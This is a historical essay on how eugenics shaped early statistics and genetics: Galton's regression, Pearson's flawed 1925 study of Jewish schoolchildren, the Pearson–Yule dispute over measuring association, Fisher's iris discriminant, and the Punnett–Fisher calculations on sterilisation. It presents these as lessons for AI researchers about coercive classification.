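# How Statistics and Genetics Dealt with Eugenics, and What It Implies for AI Researchers

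## Eugenics and the sciences that grew up with it

Eugenics is the programme of improving a human population by influencing who has children. It began in Britain in the late nineteenth century and spread through Europe and North America in the early twentieth, when several governments used it to justify confining or sterilising people they judged unfit to be parents. A number of the founders of modern statistics and genetics belonged to the movement and brought it methods of measurement, a theory of heredity and their standing as scientists. The history matters to researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) because some of their methods also sort people into categories, and an authority can then impose something on those people without their consent, a combination that can be called "coercive classification".

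Francis Galton, an English gentleman scientist and half-cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in his *Inquiries into Human Faculty and Its Development* (1883). He wanted a short term for "the science of improving stock", which he meant to include every influence that would help the "more suitable races or strains of blood" to prevail over the rest. His definition did not specify who would decide which people were more suitable.

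Positive eugenics means encouraging people whose qualities eugenicists value to have children, and negative eugenics means discouraging or preventing others from having them. Galton wanted both. He thought the state should promote marriages among elites and discourage breeding by those "afflicted by lunacy, feeble-mindedness, habitual criminality, and pauperism", according to *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics*, an essay in Nautilus. ("Feeble-minded" was a period label for people whom doctors or officials judged mentally deficient.) Britain soon had mild examples of both. Parents received income tax rebates, which eugenicists hoped would raise the birth rate of the professional classes, and the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 let the authorities institutionalise "feeble-minded" people indefinitely. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) lists both measures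 among the early successes of the Eugenics Education Society, a propaganda and lobbying group that started in London in 1907 and had more than 1,000 members by 1914.

Historians disagree about how widely the word "eugenics" should apply after 1945. In an older view, eugenics collapsed with Nazi Germany or declined as genetics matured. Aylward and colleagues side with scholars who stress continuity, noting that sterilisation programmes in the United States and Canada continued after the war.

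### Galton, Pearson and Fisher

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton (1822–1911) tried to show that ability runs in families by counting how many eminent men had eminent relatives. Eminent families also hand down money and connections, and his count could not separate the effects of these from those of talent. In the same book he ranked races by intellect and put Africans well below Europeans. He left most of his fortune to University College London (UCL) to fund work on eugenics, including a professorship, the Galton chair.

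Karl Pearson (1857–1936), the first to hold that chair, was a professor of applied mathematics who turned Galton's ideas into a mathematical discipline. He founded the journal *Biometrika* in 1901 with Galton and the zoologist Raphael Weldon, and he devised the chi-squared test, which measures how far observations differ from a theory's predictions. He also held that nations advance by recruiting from their "better stocks" and by war with "inferior races". In 1925 he started a second journal, *Annals of Eugenics*, whose first volume included his argument against Jewish immigration.

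Ronald Fisher (1890–1962) took over the chair in 1933. As a mathematics student at Cambridge he had helped found the university's eugenics society, and during the First World War the Eugenics Education Society paid him £100 a year for about a quarter of his working time. From 1919 he worked at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station, where he developed much of what students now learn about designing experiments, such as assigning treatments at random so that the comparison is fair. His *Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) begins with the mathematics of evolution and ends with a eugenic theory of why civilisations decline. He publicly supported the campaign for sterilisation and supplied calculations for it. UCL and several scientific societies have since removed one or more of the three men's names from rooms, buildings, lectures and prizes.

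Scholars disagree about whether eugenics shaped the methods themselves. The Nautilus essay argues that the faults of significance testing, which checks whether a result could easily have arisen by chance, are left over from its original use in detecting racial differences. That claim goes further than the essay's own evidence, since a puzzle about crab shell measurements started Pearson toward his test. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) traces much of Fisher's inspiration to practical problems, especially in agriculture. It was written by seven scientists sympathetic to Fisher, including a former student of his, but his work at Rothamsted supports them on this point. Regression and correlation are much more closely linked to eugenics.

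### Regression and correlation

Galton had first noticed regression in sweet peas, though he admitted that he cared about the seeds only as a way to learn about human heredity. In people he studied height, and in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) he used the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples, taken from family records he had obtained by offering prizes. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to make it comparable with a man's, then averaged each couple's heights into a figure he called the mid-parent.

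The average height in this population was 68¼ inches. Tall couples had children who were taller than average, but by less than their parents were, and short couples had children who were shorter than average, also by less than their parents were. On average, a child's height differed from 68¼ inches by two-thirds as much as the mid-parent height did. So a couple with a mid-parent height of 71¼ inches, three inches above average, could expect children of about 70¼ inches. Galton called this movement toward the average "regression". Statisticians now use the word for any method that estimates one quantity from another in this way.

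Why, then, does a population not end up all the same height? Galton's answer was an equation that adds squares. Half the population lay within 1.7 inches of the average, and half the children of similar parents lay within 1.5 inches of their own group's average. Averaging two parents halves the squared spread, and regression multiplies it by the square of two-thirds:

(2/3)² × 1.7²/2 + 1.5² ≈ 1.7²

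The first term is the variation between families, and the second is the variation within them. Together they give the same spread as in the previous generation.

Regression occurs whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated, but Galton explained it by ancestry. He argued that a child inherits partly from remote ancestors, who taken together are ordinary, and that they dilute the parents' peculiarity as water dilutes wine. His own table shows that regression doesn't require this cause. When he read the figures from children to parents, he found that a man's mid-parent most probably deviated from the average only a third as far as the man did, even though parents do not inherit from their children.

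Correlation measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from -1 to 1. At 1 they rise in perfect step, at 0 neither tends to rise or fall with the other, and at -1 one falls exactly as the other rises. When both have the same spread, the correlation equals the regression fraction. Galton reasoned in *Natural Inheritance* (1889) that one parent contributes half of what the mid-parent does, so the fraction for a single parent is one-third. By that reasoning, the correlation between a father's height and his child's was about 0.33.

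None of this explains why the two vary together. Galton had picked height partly because upbringing has little effect on it, but Pearson applied the method to character. In 1904 he reported that some 4,000 pairs of siblings resembled each other about as closely in "vivacity" and "introspection" as in eye colour, and he concluded that people inherit their temperaments just as they inherit their bodies. He advised the nation's leaders that intelligence had to be bred. But siblings share a home as well as parents. Heredity alone might produce the correlation for eye colour while heredity and upbringing together produced the one for temperament, and Pearson's calculation could not distinguish the two cases. A 1909 notice headed *The Groundwork of Eugenics* reported that the founding claims of his Eugenics Laboratory included the equal inheritance of all human qualities.

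### Mendel's followers and Galton's

Gregor Mendel, an Augustinian friar in Brünn (now Brno), worked out a different account of heredity by crossing peas. He presented it in 1865, but biologists took little notice until 1900. In his account, offspring inherit separate units, now called genes, rather than a blend of their parents' traits. A person has two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent, and passes on one of the two at random to each child.

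A gene can come in several variants. A recessive variant shows its effect only in people who inherit it from both parents. Someone with one copy is a carrier, who can pass the variant on without showing the trait. When two carriers have a child, the child has a one in four chance of inheriting two copies and showing the trait, a one in two chance of being a carrier, and a one in four chance of not inheriting the variant. If the trait is rare, most copies of the variant are in carriers, whom nobody at the time could identify. This fact was central to the argument over what sterilisation could achieve.

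The Cambridge biologist William Bateson became Mendel's chief advocate and in 1905 gave genetics its name. Pearson and Weldon, known as the Biometricians, opposed him. They worked from measurements of whole populations, while Bateson's Mendelians bred plants and animals and counted the results. Height was hard for the Mendelians to explain, because people do not come in tall and short kinds as Mendel's peas did. *The relative roles of politics and science* (Forsdyke, 2014) describes six exhausting years that ended with a Mendelian victory in 1906, the year Weldon died. *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics* (Davis, 2022) treats the feud as the unravelling of a scientific community. Weldon objected that inherited and environmental causes interact as a body develops, so a gene need not produce the same character everywhere. Aylward and colleagues trace this view through his Oxford circle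 to J. B. S. Haldane, who later used it against the cruder eugenicists.

Eugenicists wanted the quarrel between Mendelians and biometricians to stop. In 1910 Montague Crackanthorpe, a barrister and president of the Eugenics Education Society, told its members that "Eugenics requires the services of both". A year later Fisher, still an undergraduate, told the Cambridge eugenics society that he had devoted himself almost entirely to Mendelism and biometry because they were the lines of research that mattered for eugenics.

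Fisher's 1918 paper, "The correlation between relatives on the supposition of Mendelian inheritance", joined Mendelian genetics with the statistical study of continuous traits. If many genes each add or subtract a little height, each gene can pass from parent to child as Mendel described while the totals form a smooth bell curve, much as the totals from many coin tosses do. Fisher introduced the term "variance" for the average squared deviation from the mean, and showed how to divide a trait's variance among its causes. In the simplest case, where the effects of genes just add up and couples form at random, the expected correlation between parent and child is half the genetic share of the variance. It would be 0.5 if genes accounted for all the variation and 0.3 if they accounted for 60 per cent. Siblings are harder to analyse because recessive variants and a shared home both make them more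 alike than parent and child, so a researcher has to make an assumption about upbringing to divide the variance.

Fisher's division of variance attributed very little to the environment, and he remarked at the time that this favoured eugenics over social reform. For that reason, the historian Bernard Norton called the paper a "stunning contribution to eugenics". Bodmer and colleagues answer that the paper never mentions eugenics and that its aim was to settle the scientific quarrel. Both views can be true, since Fisher did some of his writing in those years in the Eugenics Education Society's offices and also solved a real problem, with mathematics that plant and animal breeders went on to use. His conclusion did not follow from the mathematics alone. Lionel Penrose, who held the Galton chair after him and opposed eugenics, used the same method of dividing variance to argue that environment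 counted for far more than eugenicists supposed.

### Supporters, critics and William Bateson

Eugenics had supporters on both the right and the left. Arthur Balfour, a former Conservative prime minister, welcomed the delegates to the first international eugenics congress in London in 1912. Bateson's colleague Reginald Punnett also spoke there. He had already written in a textbook that "Education is to man what manure is to the pea". On the left, Haldane, who became a Marxist, mocked the Eugenics Education Society for wanting to fight the evils of inequality by preserving it, but he still believed in a socially responsible eugenics. The biologist Lancelot Hogben was harsher and accused the movement of snobbery and anti-Semitism. Yet in 1939 both men were among the 23 signatories of the "Geneticists' Manifesto", which discussed how the world's population could be improved genetically and made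 a fairer economic system a condition of doing it. Much of the argument between left and right was about the conditions under which eugenics should proceed and whom it would target.

Some geneticists preferred to keep out of eugenics, and Bateson is the best-known of them. In June 1919 he and Edith Rebecca Saunders founded the Genetical Society, and the Eugenics Education Society at once invited him to give its annual Galton Lecture. He gave the lecture in 1921 and told his hosts that he had never felt able to join them. He said that eugenics had a noble aim, the betterment of the human race, while genetics dealt with a problem of "pure physiology", and that the two would work best "without organic connexion". He called alliances between pure and applied science "as dangerous as those of spiders", because one partner is apt to devour the other. He worried that genetics, as a young science,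 could lose its independence and credibility if it tied itself to a political cause.

It is harder to say how far Bateson disapproved of eugenics itself. *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part I*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, places him among its fervent believers. Forsdyke, who admires him, presents him as a man whose warnings went unheard. Support for both readings can be found in the same few pages at the end of his 1909 textbook. Aylward and colleagues quote his forecast there that communities freer of tradition would soon apply genetics to their own populations. Forsdyke quotes Bateson's statement, a page or so later, that genetic science gave "no clear sanction" to the schemes then in circulation. In an Oxford lecture of 1912, he said that nobody who realised how little was known about human heredity could seriously support even the moderate eugenicists' plans. He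 most likely shared the general aim but distrusted the particular proposals. Shortly before his death he turned down another invitation to lecture with the words "I never feel Eugenics is my job".

Bateson died in February 1926. A year later, five scientists who belonged to both societies wrote to the members of the Genetical Society, asking them to support the Eugenics Society, as it was by then called, while it campaigned for a sterilisation law. Four members joined the Eugenics Society within weeks, including Saunders, who had founded the Genetical Society with Bateson. Bateson had kept his distance out of personal conviction, and the Genetical Society had no rule requiring other members to do the same.

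Other scientists faced versions of the same choice, with more at stake for the people whom the methods described. We can compare their cases by asking what the method contributed to the policy, who objected to it and in what capacity, whether the objectors spoke only for themselves or for a professional body, and what changed because they spoke. A professional body here means a learned society, journal, conference or university department that can speak or make rules for its field.

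## Karl Pearson's laboratory and the study of Jewish immigrant children

Galton opened a small Eugenics Record Office in London in 1904, and in 1906 he asked Pearson to take charge of it. According to the historian Eileen Magnello, Pearson thought the office too small for his kind of work. The data for one of his surveys of schoolchildren had taken five years to collect and two more to prepare for analysis, too much work for a single researcher. The office became the Galton Laboratory for National Eugenics, at UCL. Pearson ran it alongside a biometry laboratory named after the Drapers' Company, a London guild. In three pamphlets, his staff attacked an American eugenics office for applying Mendel's theory dogmatically to mental defect, according to the Legacies of Eugenics project's summary of *Pearson (1914) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*.

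Pearson started the *Annals of Eugenics* (now the *Annals of Human Genetics*) because he saw no outlet for statistical work on what he called "racial problems in man". He edited the journal and wrote in its foreword that races are no more equal than the individuals within a nation. Yet he introduced his first study there by assuring readers that the laboratory had "no political, no religious and no social prejudices".

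### The study at the Jews' Free School

Pearson wrote that study with Margaret Moul. They studied Jewish families who had fled persecution in Russia and Poland and settled in the East End of London, and asked whether a crowded country should admit such people freely. They considered testing immigrants individually for physique and intelligence, but argued that people who passed might still fail to adapt to the climate or mix with the British, and that the state could therefore reasonably consider race as well.

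All the children attended the Jews' Free School. The headmaster, L. G. Bowman, allowed the research, which took place in about 1910. Nothing in the published account suggests that parents or children could refuse. Teachers rated each pupil's intelligence on Pearson's seven-step scale, which ran from "very able" down to "mentally defective". Examiners appointed by the laboratory checked the children's health, including their eyes and the glands of their necks. The researchers also recorded clothing, cleanliness and whether the parents were literate. The tables on intelligence cover 607 boys and 559 girls. Pearson and Moul called the children a fair random sample of the population.

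They examined only Jewish children and compared them with Gentile pupils using figures that other investigators had collected elsewhere, in some cases five or ten years apart. On these figures, the Jewish children were worse dressed than Gentile children even from the poorer districts, and better dressed only than those at a "Ragged School", a charity school for the destitute. The Jewish girls had lower intelligence ratings than Gentile girls in every type of council school, while the boys' ratings were about the same as those of Gentile boys. Pearson also found no significant correlation between intelligence and health, cleanliness or nutrition, and took this to mean that a better environment would not raise intelligence.

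Pearson and Moul based their policy conclusion on a rule of their own. They held that the immigrants' physique and habits were certainly no better than the natives' and probably a good deal worse, so they argued that Britain should admit them only if their average intelligence was "so markedly superior" that it compensated. The boys' ratings did not meet that standard, and the girls' ratings were lower still. Taking boys and girls together, they declared the immigrants "somewhat inferior physically and mentally to the native population". They admitted that some of the children had done brilliantly, but said that no cattle breeder buys a whole herd for the sake of one or two fine specimens. They suggested that most of these families might find a home in Palestine or some other less crowded land.

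### Where the argument breaks down

Delzell and Poliak (2012), in *Karl Pearson and Eugenics*, re-examined the study as statisticians and found faults at nearly every stage. The worst is its comparison of Jewish with Gentile children. Moshe Brill, a psychologist who reviewed the study in 1936, pointed out that only 6 per cent of the Jewish children's fathers were native-born or naturalised and about 72 per cent did low-grade labour. Ancestry, poverty, recent migration, a foreign language at home and different teachers all separated the Jewish children from the Gentile ones. Any of these could have lowered their ratings, and Pearson and Moul had no way to tell which did.

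Pearson and Moul's own tables give reason to doubt the teachers' ratings. Teachers placed 53 per cent of the boys in the grade "intelligent" or above, but only 33 per cent of the girls. Race cannot explain this 20-point gap, because the boys and girls came from the same immigrant community and the sample apparently included many siblings. A difference in how teachers judged boys and girls could explain it. Pearson and Moul nevertheless read the girls' low ratings as evidence about Jews.

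Pearson and Moul also tested whether literate parents had brighter children. They found no significant difference across seven grades of intelligence, then merged the grades into two and tested again, which increased the risk of a false positive. Among boys, 57 per cent of those with two literate parents were in the upper group, compared with 48 per cent of the others. For girls the figures were 36 and 30 per cent. Delzell and Poliak applied Pearson's own chi-squared test to the merged tables. If literacy made no difference, gaps at least this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 for the boys and 21 times in 100 for the girls. Pearson and Moul wrote that the boys' result "confirms" the girls', but a significant result for boys does not make the girls' result significant. They reasonably concluded that illiteracy reflected a lack of schooling more than a lack of intelligence, then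 asked whether an illiterate man could make a good citizen.

The passage on tuberculosis shows the same habit more plainly. William Feldman, a London physician, had reported that the disease killed 13.3 per 10,000 London Jews a year and 17.9 per 10,000 Gentiles. Pearson and Moul objected that his rates might not allow for differences in age, and that he had used data from one borough, Whitechapel, though they themselves were generalising from one school. In place of his figures they gave higher Jewish death rates from two Polish towns, without Gentile rates from the same towns for comparison. They counted a low death rate against the immigrants as well as a high one, adding that if Jews did die less often of the disease, they might merely be ill for longer, and that a chronically sick population could be less efficient.

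Pearson and Moul's treatment of clothing had a similar problem. *Statistical Prejudice*, a chapter on eugenics and economics, notes that eugenicists regarded thrift as a mark of superior stock. Pearson and Moul had tried to compare families of similar income, so parents who spent less on clothes may have been saving or paying for education. They did not check. The chapter also accuses Pearson of breaking his own rule against discarding extreme values when he dismissed the brilliant children. That goes too far, since he kept those children in his averages, but he did decide that an average should determine how every individual in the group was treated.

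No data could have supported that last step, or the rule that immigrants must be markedly superior. Even if the Jewish and Gentile children had scored the same, the rule would have kept the Jewish families out.

### The critics of the 1920s

Pearson heard several of these objections before he published. In 1922 he presented the work to the Union of Jewish Literary Societies, and letters to *The Jewish Chronicle* followed. E. I. Spiers complained that Pearson had studied only a small part of the immigrant population. Samuel Dainow questioned the use of intelligence scales on children who did not speak English at home. Bowman, the headmaster, publicly disputed the findings and said he had not known that the research concerned immigration policy. Pearson published anyway in 1925, with the same sample, and the instalments continued until 1928. Feldman replied in the *British Medical Journal*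 in 1926 that the study had left out the evidence for Jewish resistance to tuberculosis.

Mary Davies and A. G. Hughes objected to Pearson's study and published their own in 1927. They chose several schools that Jewish and non-Jewish children attended together and whose pupils came from similar social classes. The Jewish children did better in many categories of the standardised tests, and they also scored higher when teachers rated the same children on Pearson's scale. Brill thought the samples within each age group were small and noted that the study had not ruled out a language handicap, but its design removed the main fault in Pearson's.

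Their result also settled an older dispute. The statistician George Udny Yule, once Pearson's assistant, had called teachers' estimates of intelligence "absolutely valueless" when the Galton Laboratory used them in an earlier memoir. Heron (1911) defended them for the laboratory in *Mental Defect, Mal-Nutrition, and the Teacher's Appreciation of Intelligence*, using figures from Aberdeen, where the ratings correlated at 0.70 or more with examination places. Davies and Hughes concluded that teachers' estimates from different schools cannot be compared. So even if Heron was right that a teacher ranks pupils sensibly within a school, Pearson could still be wrong to compare the Jews' Free School with others.

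All these critics spoke for themselves or for the community Pearson had described. Two American scientists, S. J. Holmes and E. A. Hooton, reviewed the new journal favourably, and Holmes defended Pearson against the suspicion of prejudice. Parliament had restricted immigration before 1925, so the study did not cause the restriction, but it gave supporters of the policy scientific work to cite. Arthur Henry Lane, who wrote the book *The Alien Menace*, urged every statesman to obtain the *Annals*.

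### Yule's quarrel with Pearson over four numbers

Pearson and Moul measured the link between literacy and intelligence with the tetrachoric correlation, which Pearson had devised for heredity research in 1900 and used in the 1904 study of siblings' temperaments. Yule challenged the method's basis, and historians have since used the dispute to ask whether eugenics shaped statistical methods themselves.

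Suppose that 200 people catch smallpox, half of them vaccinated:

| | Recovered | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 90 | 10 |
| Unvaccinated | 60 | 40 |

Vaccination and recovery clearly go together, but how closely? Yule's first answer, from 1900, was a coefficient he called Q. Multiply the two numbers on one diagonal (90 × 40 = 3,600) and the two on the other (10 × 60 = 600), then divide the difference by the sum:

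Q = (3,600 − 600) / (3,600 + 600) ≈ 0.71

Yule chose this formula because it equals 0 when the two attributes are unrelated and 1 when nobody falls into one of the cells that count against the association. He offered no theory behind it. In *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, Yule (1912) noted the practical advantage that Q doesn't depend on how active the vaccination authorities are. If ten times as many unvaccinated people had fallen ill and the same share of them had died, Q would still be 0.71.

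The phi coefficient is simply the ordinary correlation, with each attribute scored as 1 or 0. It has the same difference on top, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

phi = 3,000 / √(100 × 100 × 150 × 50) ≈ 0.35

With ten times as many unvaccinated patients, phi would drop to about 0.18.

Pearson assumed that a continuous scale underlies each two-way division. For smallpox he named the scales "strength to resist" the disease and "degree of effective vaccination", and he assumed that the two together follow a bell-shaped distribution. Half the patients are vaccinated, so the dividing line for vaccination falls at the middle of its scale. Three-quarters recover, so the line for recovery falls about two-thirds of a standard deviation from the middle. If the hidden quantities were unrelated, 37.5 per cent of patients would be both vaccinated and recovered, but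 the table has 45 per cent. The tetrachoric coefficient is the correlation between the hidden quantities that would produce that 45 per cent, here about 0.57.

Yule admired the mathematics but rejected the premise. He wrote that among people who had died of smallpox, "no one of them is more dead or less dead than another". Four numbers are also not enough to check whether the hidden distribution has the right shape. Pearson himself had tried the method on Galton's heights of fathers and sons, for which he had the full measurements. The coefficient changed depending on where he divided the heights, by more than sampling error would explain, and he blamed the assumption of a bell-shaped distribution. Yule complained that Pearson forgot this warning within weeks and went on to use the coefficient for eye colour in people and coat colour in horses.

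According to *Novometric Statistical Analysis and the Pearson-Yule Debate* (Yarnold, 2016), Pearson took the categories to reflect an underlying continuum, while Yule took them to be naturally separate. Neither assumption suits every case, since death is a separate state but "intelligent" and "slow" are labels for parts of a continuous range.

Pearson's research on heredity gave him a strong reason to prefer the tetrachoric coefficient to phi. He wanted to compare how alike siblings were in temperament and in height, but for temperament he had only categories, and phi depends on where the categories divide. If two siblings' hidden qualities correlate at 0.5, phi is 0.33 when the line falls at the middle of each scale and 0.25 when it separates off the top tenth. The tetrachoric coefficient would be 0.5 in both cases, provided that the hidden qualities followed the bell-shaped distribution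 it assumes. It let Pearson report one figure of inheritance for eye color, height and conscientiousness. The comparison was only as sound as that assumption, and he had no measurements of conscientiousness with which to test it.

In 1904 Pearson calculated that Mendel's theory implied a correlation of one-third between parent and child. Yule showed that this figure is exactly phi for a single gene, where a person either has the recessive trait or does not. Yet when the anthropologist Franz Boas proposed phi in 1909, Pearson replied that it was not a true correlation. Heron later classed it with methods that could never give correct results, and Yule called the episode a comedy of errors.

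### Whether a method carries its origin

In *Statistics in Britain 1865–1930* (1981), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie used this dispute to argue that, for Galton, Pearson and Fisher, eugenics "did not merely motivate their statistical work but affected its content". Pearson's eugenics required a measure of the strength of inheritance that he could compare across physical and mental traits, and he designed one. Yule took no part in the eugenics movement and mostly wanted to know whether two things, such as vaccination and survival, were associated. Each man's measure suited his purpose, and a neutral observer could not have chosen between them on mathematical grounds alone.

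A. W. F. Edwards, a Cambridge geneticist whom Fisher had taught, reviewed the book. His review, *Hereditary Genius*, praised the chapter on the dispute for breaking new ground but called the social theory either obvious or unnecessary. He wrote that Galton's thoughts of course reflected his background, as everyone's do. He also reported that MacKenzie gave up much of the claim about Fisher and looked outside eugenics for what was new in Fisher's statistics. Magnello objects to the account of Pearson too. *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics* rejects the view that Pearson created his methods to solve eugenic problems, and stresses that he managed the biometric and eugenics laboratories separately, in different rooms. The laboratories were separate but shared methods, and the teachers at the Jews' Free School used a scale named after the biometric laboratory.

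MacKenzie's argument is most convincing about the tetrachoric coefficient, where it explains why a researcher preferred one legitimate measure to another without implying that the preferred measure is wrong. Delzell and Poliak checked Pearson's tetrachoric figures with a standard routine in modern statistical software. They could reproduce the boys' figures but not the girls', and they suspect the mismatch came from a slip.

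Aubrey Clayton, the mathematician who wrote the Nautilus essay, bases his broader claim about significance testing partly on one of Pearson's first worked examples. Pearson analyzed skulls from fifth- to seventh-century graves in southern Germany and took an asymmetry in their measurements as a sign of two races. Clayton notes that Pearson used the word "homogeneous" both for data from a single population and for the kind of nation he wanted. He extends the argument to correlation and other measures of association in a later Los Angeles Review of Books essay, *The "Correlation" Between Statistics and Eugenics*.

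The shared word is weak evidence, because the test works the same way whether the populations are races, crabs or batches of seed. Clayton's argument about authority is stronger. He argues that Pearson and his circle presented statisticians as impartial referees, and that critics of the study of Jewish children had to get through hundreds of pages of formulas before they could dispute its conclusion. Pearson's statement that his laboratory had no prejudices supported this image of impartiality.

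Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, had taken an opposing view of the methods two months before Clayton's first essay, in a blog post titled *RA Fisher and the science of hatred*. He wrote that without the racism, the mathematical and statistical methods "hold up just fine", but he also thought statisticians had been wrong for years not to recognise how central racism was to their field's history. He linked the racism to the statistics through what he called the fallacy of measurement, in which researchers mistake what they can measure for what they care about. Pearson's study of Jewish children fits this description well, because he asserted that his scale measured "innate mental power" when it recorded a teacher's opinion of a child who might speak Yiddish at home. Statisticians still disagree about how far the methods themselves are to blame. Mao (2026), in *How statistical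 is eugenics?*, told colleagues in Melbourne of having long treated regression and correlation as abstractions from probability theory.

### Fisher's irises

A paper that Fisher published in the *Annals of Eugenics* in 1936, "The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems", offers a good test of Gelman's view. Fisher wanted to tell species of iris apart. He had the length and width of the petals and sepals of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species, most of them measurements by the botanist Edgar Anderson. His idea was to combine the four numbers into a single score, with weights that push the species' average scores as far apart as possible relative to the spread within each species. If m₁ and m₂ are the average scores and s² is the variance within a species, the weights should make (m₁ − m₂)² / s² as large as they can. For two of the species, *setosa* and *versicolor*, Fisher's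 answer was roughly:

score = sepal length + 5.9 × sepal width − 7.1 × petal length − 10.1 × petal width

With measurements in centimetres, *setosa* flowers average about 12 on this score and *versicolor* flowers about −21, with a standard deviation of only about 3 within each species. A botanist can classify a new flower by checking which side of the midpoint its score, called the linear discriminant, falls on.

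Fisher mentioned at the start of the paper that colleagues had already used the idea on human bones, to compare men's and women's jaws and to trace change over time in Egyptian skulls. The journal and these first applications were both part of eugenics and racial measurement. The formula did not depend on either, and economists later used it to predict which companies would go bankrupt. Machine Learning Times, a trade publication, lists discriminant analysis among Fisher's contributions and describes the methods that statisticians developed for eugenics as sound.

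Fisher's data were also much better than Pearson's. The *setosa* and *versicolor* plants grew in the same colony, so differences in soil and weather could not be mistaken for differences between species, and botanists could identify the species without the formula. Pearson had no independent way to identify innate intelligence, and his Jewish and Gentile children came from different schools and different years. Fisher's discriminant would also have separated those two groups of children, given their measurements, but the result would have had all the faults of Pearson's comparison.

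Students of machine learning still use Fisher's iris data as a first exercise in classification. Some teachers have replaced it with measurements of Antarctic penguins because Fisher published the iris data in the *Annals of Eugenics*, and they can teach the same formula with the penguin data.

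## The calculation of what sterilisation would achieve

Twelve years before his iris paper, Fisher wrote a much simpler piece of mathematics for the eugenics movement. "The Elimination of Mental Defect", published in *The Eugenics Review* in July 1924, answered a 1917 article by Punnett, the professor of genetics at Cambridge. Both men calculated how fast "feeble-mindedness" would become rarer if nobody with that label had children, using the same formula and, at first, the same starting figure. Opponents of sterilisation quoted Punnett's answer, while the Eugenics Society handed out thousands of copies of Fisher's.

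### Selection against a recessive variant

Both calculations depend on the assumption that a single recessive variant causes "feeble-mindedness". Penrose's research in the 1930s did much to discredit this assumption.

Let q be the variant's share of all copies of the gene in the population, and p the share of the ordinary version, so that p + q = 1. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, a child has a chance q of receiving the variant from each parent. A fraction q² of children are affected, 2pq are carriers and p² have no copy. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy and the German physician Wilhelm Weinberg worked out these proportions independently in 1908. *Century of Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium* compares their rule to Newton's first law of motion, because the proportions stay the same until something such as selection disturbs them.

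Suppose 1 per cent of a population of 10,000 is affected. The variant's share of all copies of the gene, q, is then 0.1, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. There are 100 affected people, 1,800 carriers and 8,100 people without the variant. If none of the 100 affected people has children, the next generation will inherit its genes from the other 9,900. They have 19,800 copies of the gene, of which 1,800 are the variant, one in each carrier. The variant's share has fallen from 1/10 to 1/11, so 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121 of the next generation, or 0.83 per cent, will be affected.

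The same steps work for any starting frequency:

new q = pq / (p² + 2pq) = q / (1 + q)

Taking the reciprocal of both sides gives 1/new q = 1/q + 1, so the reciprocal of q rises by exactly one in each generation. The rarer the variant, the smaller the proportional fall in q. A rise from 10 to 11 lowers q by 9 per cent, but a rise from 100 to 101 lowers it by only 1 per cent, because by then 99 of every 100 copies are in carriers, who go on having children.

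### Punnett's 8,000 years

Punnett asked his friend Hardy for help with the mathematics and drew up a table of how many generations each tenfold reduction would take. Going from 1 affected person in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would take 22 generations, from there to 1 in 10,000 would take 68, and from there to 1 in 100,000 would take 216. The rule gives the same three numbers, since 1/q at those four incidences is 10, 31.6, 100 and 316.2.

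He then turned to the United States, where the Harvard geneticist Edward East had put the "feeble-minded" at 3 per 1,000. Bodmer and colleagues quote Punnett's conclusion that reducing this to 1 in 100,000 would take "something over 250 generations, or about 8000 years". The reciprocal of q has to rise from 18.3 to 316.2, which takes 298 generations. Punnett's 250 was imprecise, but 298 generations of 27 years each come to about 8,000 years.

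Punnett still supported eugenics. He had joined the Eugenics Education Society in 1912, and at that year's international congress he had recommended eliminating "feeble-mindedness" by segregation, which meant keeping people in institutions to prevent them from having children. In 1917 he still thought a world without the "feeble-minded" a "most desirable goal". According to Aylward and colleagues, he concluded that eugenicists would have to find the carriers and restrict their reproduction too. He and East hoped that the trait might not be fully recessive, in which case carriers might show some sign of it.

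By Punnett's own figures, about 10 per cent of Americans were carriers, roughly 35 for every affected person. Anyone who accepted his arithmetic and his aim therefore had a reason to interfere with far more people than before. Penrose (1946) later pointed out that if every harmful variant counted, the same reasoning would apply to most people, since probably two in three carry at least one serious recessive defect.

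### Fisher's 17 per cent

The Central Association for Mental Welfare, which was concerned with the care of people classed as mentally deficient, used Punnett's figures in pamphlets against sterilisation. Other opponents cited them at a British Medical Association debate in 1923. Fisher complained that Punnett had "inadvertently supplied material for anti-eugenic propaganda" and wrote a reply with encouragement from the Eugenics Society's leaders.

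His first move was to present the same numbers differently. Punnett had counted the generations to each tenfold reduction, and Fisher worked out the percentage reduction after each generation. Starting from 1 per cent, the rule gives:

| Generations in which no affected person has children | Affected people per 10,000 | Reduction since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | none |
| 1 | 83 | 17% |
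| 2 | 69 | 31% |
| 3 | 59 | 41% |
| 10 | 25 | 75% |
| 22 | 10 | 90% |
| 90 | 1 | 99% |

Fisher's figures come from the first few rows, where incidence falls by 17.4 per cent in one generation and by more than 40 per cent in three. Punnett's come from the last two rows and beyond, and show when the trait would become very rare. A government that paid for institutions would care more about how many fewer people would have the trait a generation from now, which Fisher's figures show. He promised a 17 per cent cut in "public expenditure and personal misery".

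Paul (2001), in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses*, uses this episode to dispute the common belief that genetics discredited eugenics by showing that selection was too slow. In 1912 the American geneticist Charles Davenport expected one generation of segregation to reduce the "crop of defectives" to practically nothing, and claims like his did go out of use. But Paul finds no committed eugenicist who gave up the cause because of the arithmetic. Fisher noted that eugenics had never aimed to eliminate the last affected person. The American geneticist H. S. Jennings, who did much to explain the calculation to the public, still thought that "every case saved is a gain". Paul also points out that the Scandinavian countries, Germany and Japan adopted compulsory sterilisation laws between 1933 and 1940, well after geneticists understood how slow selection would be.

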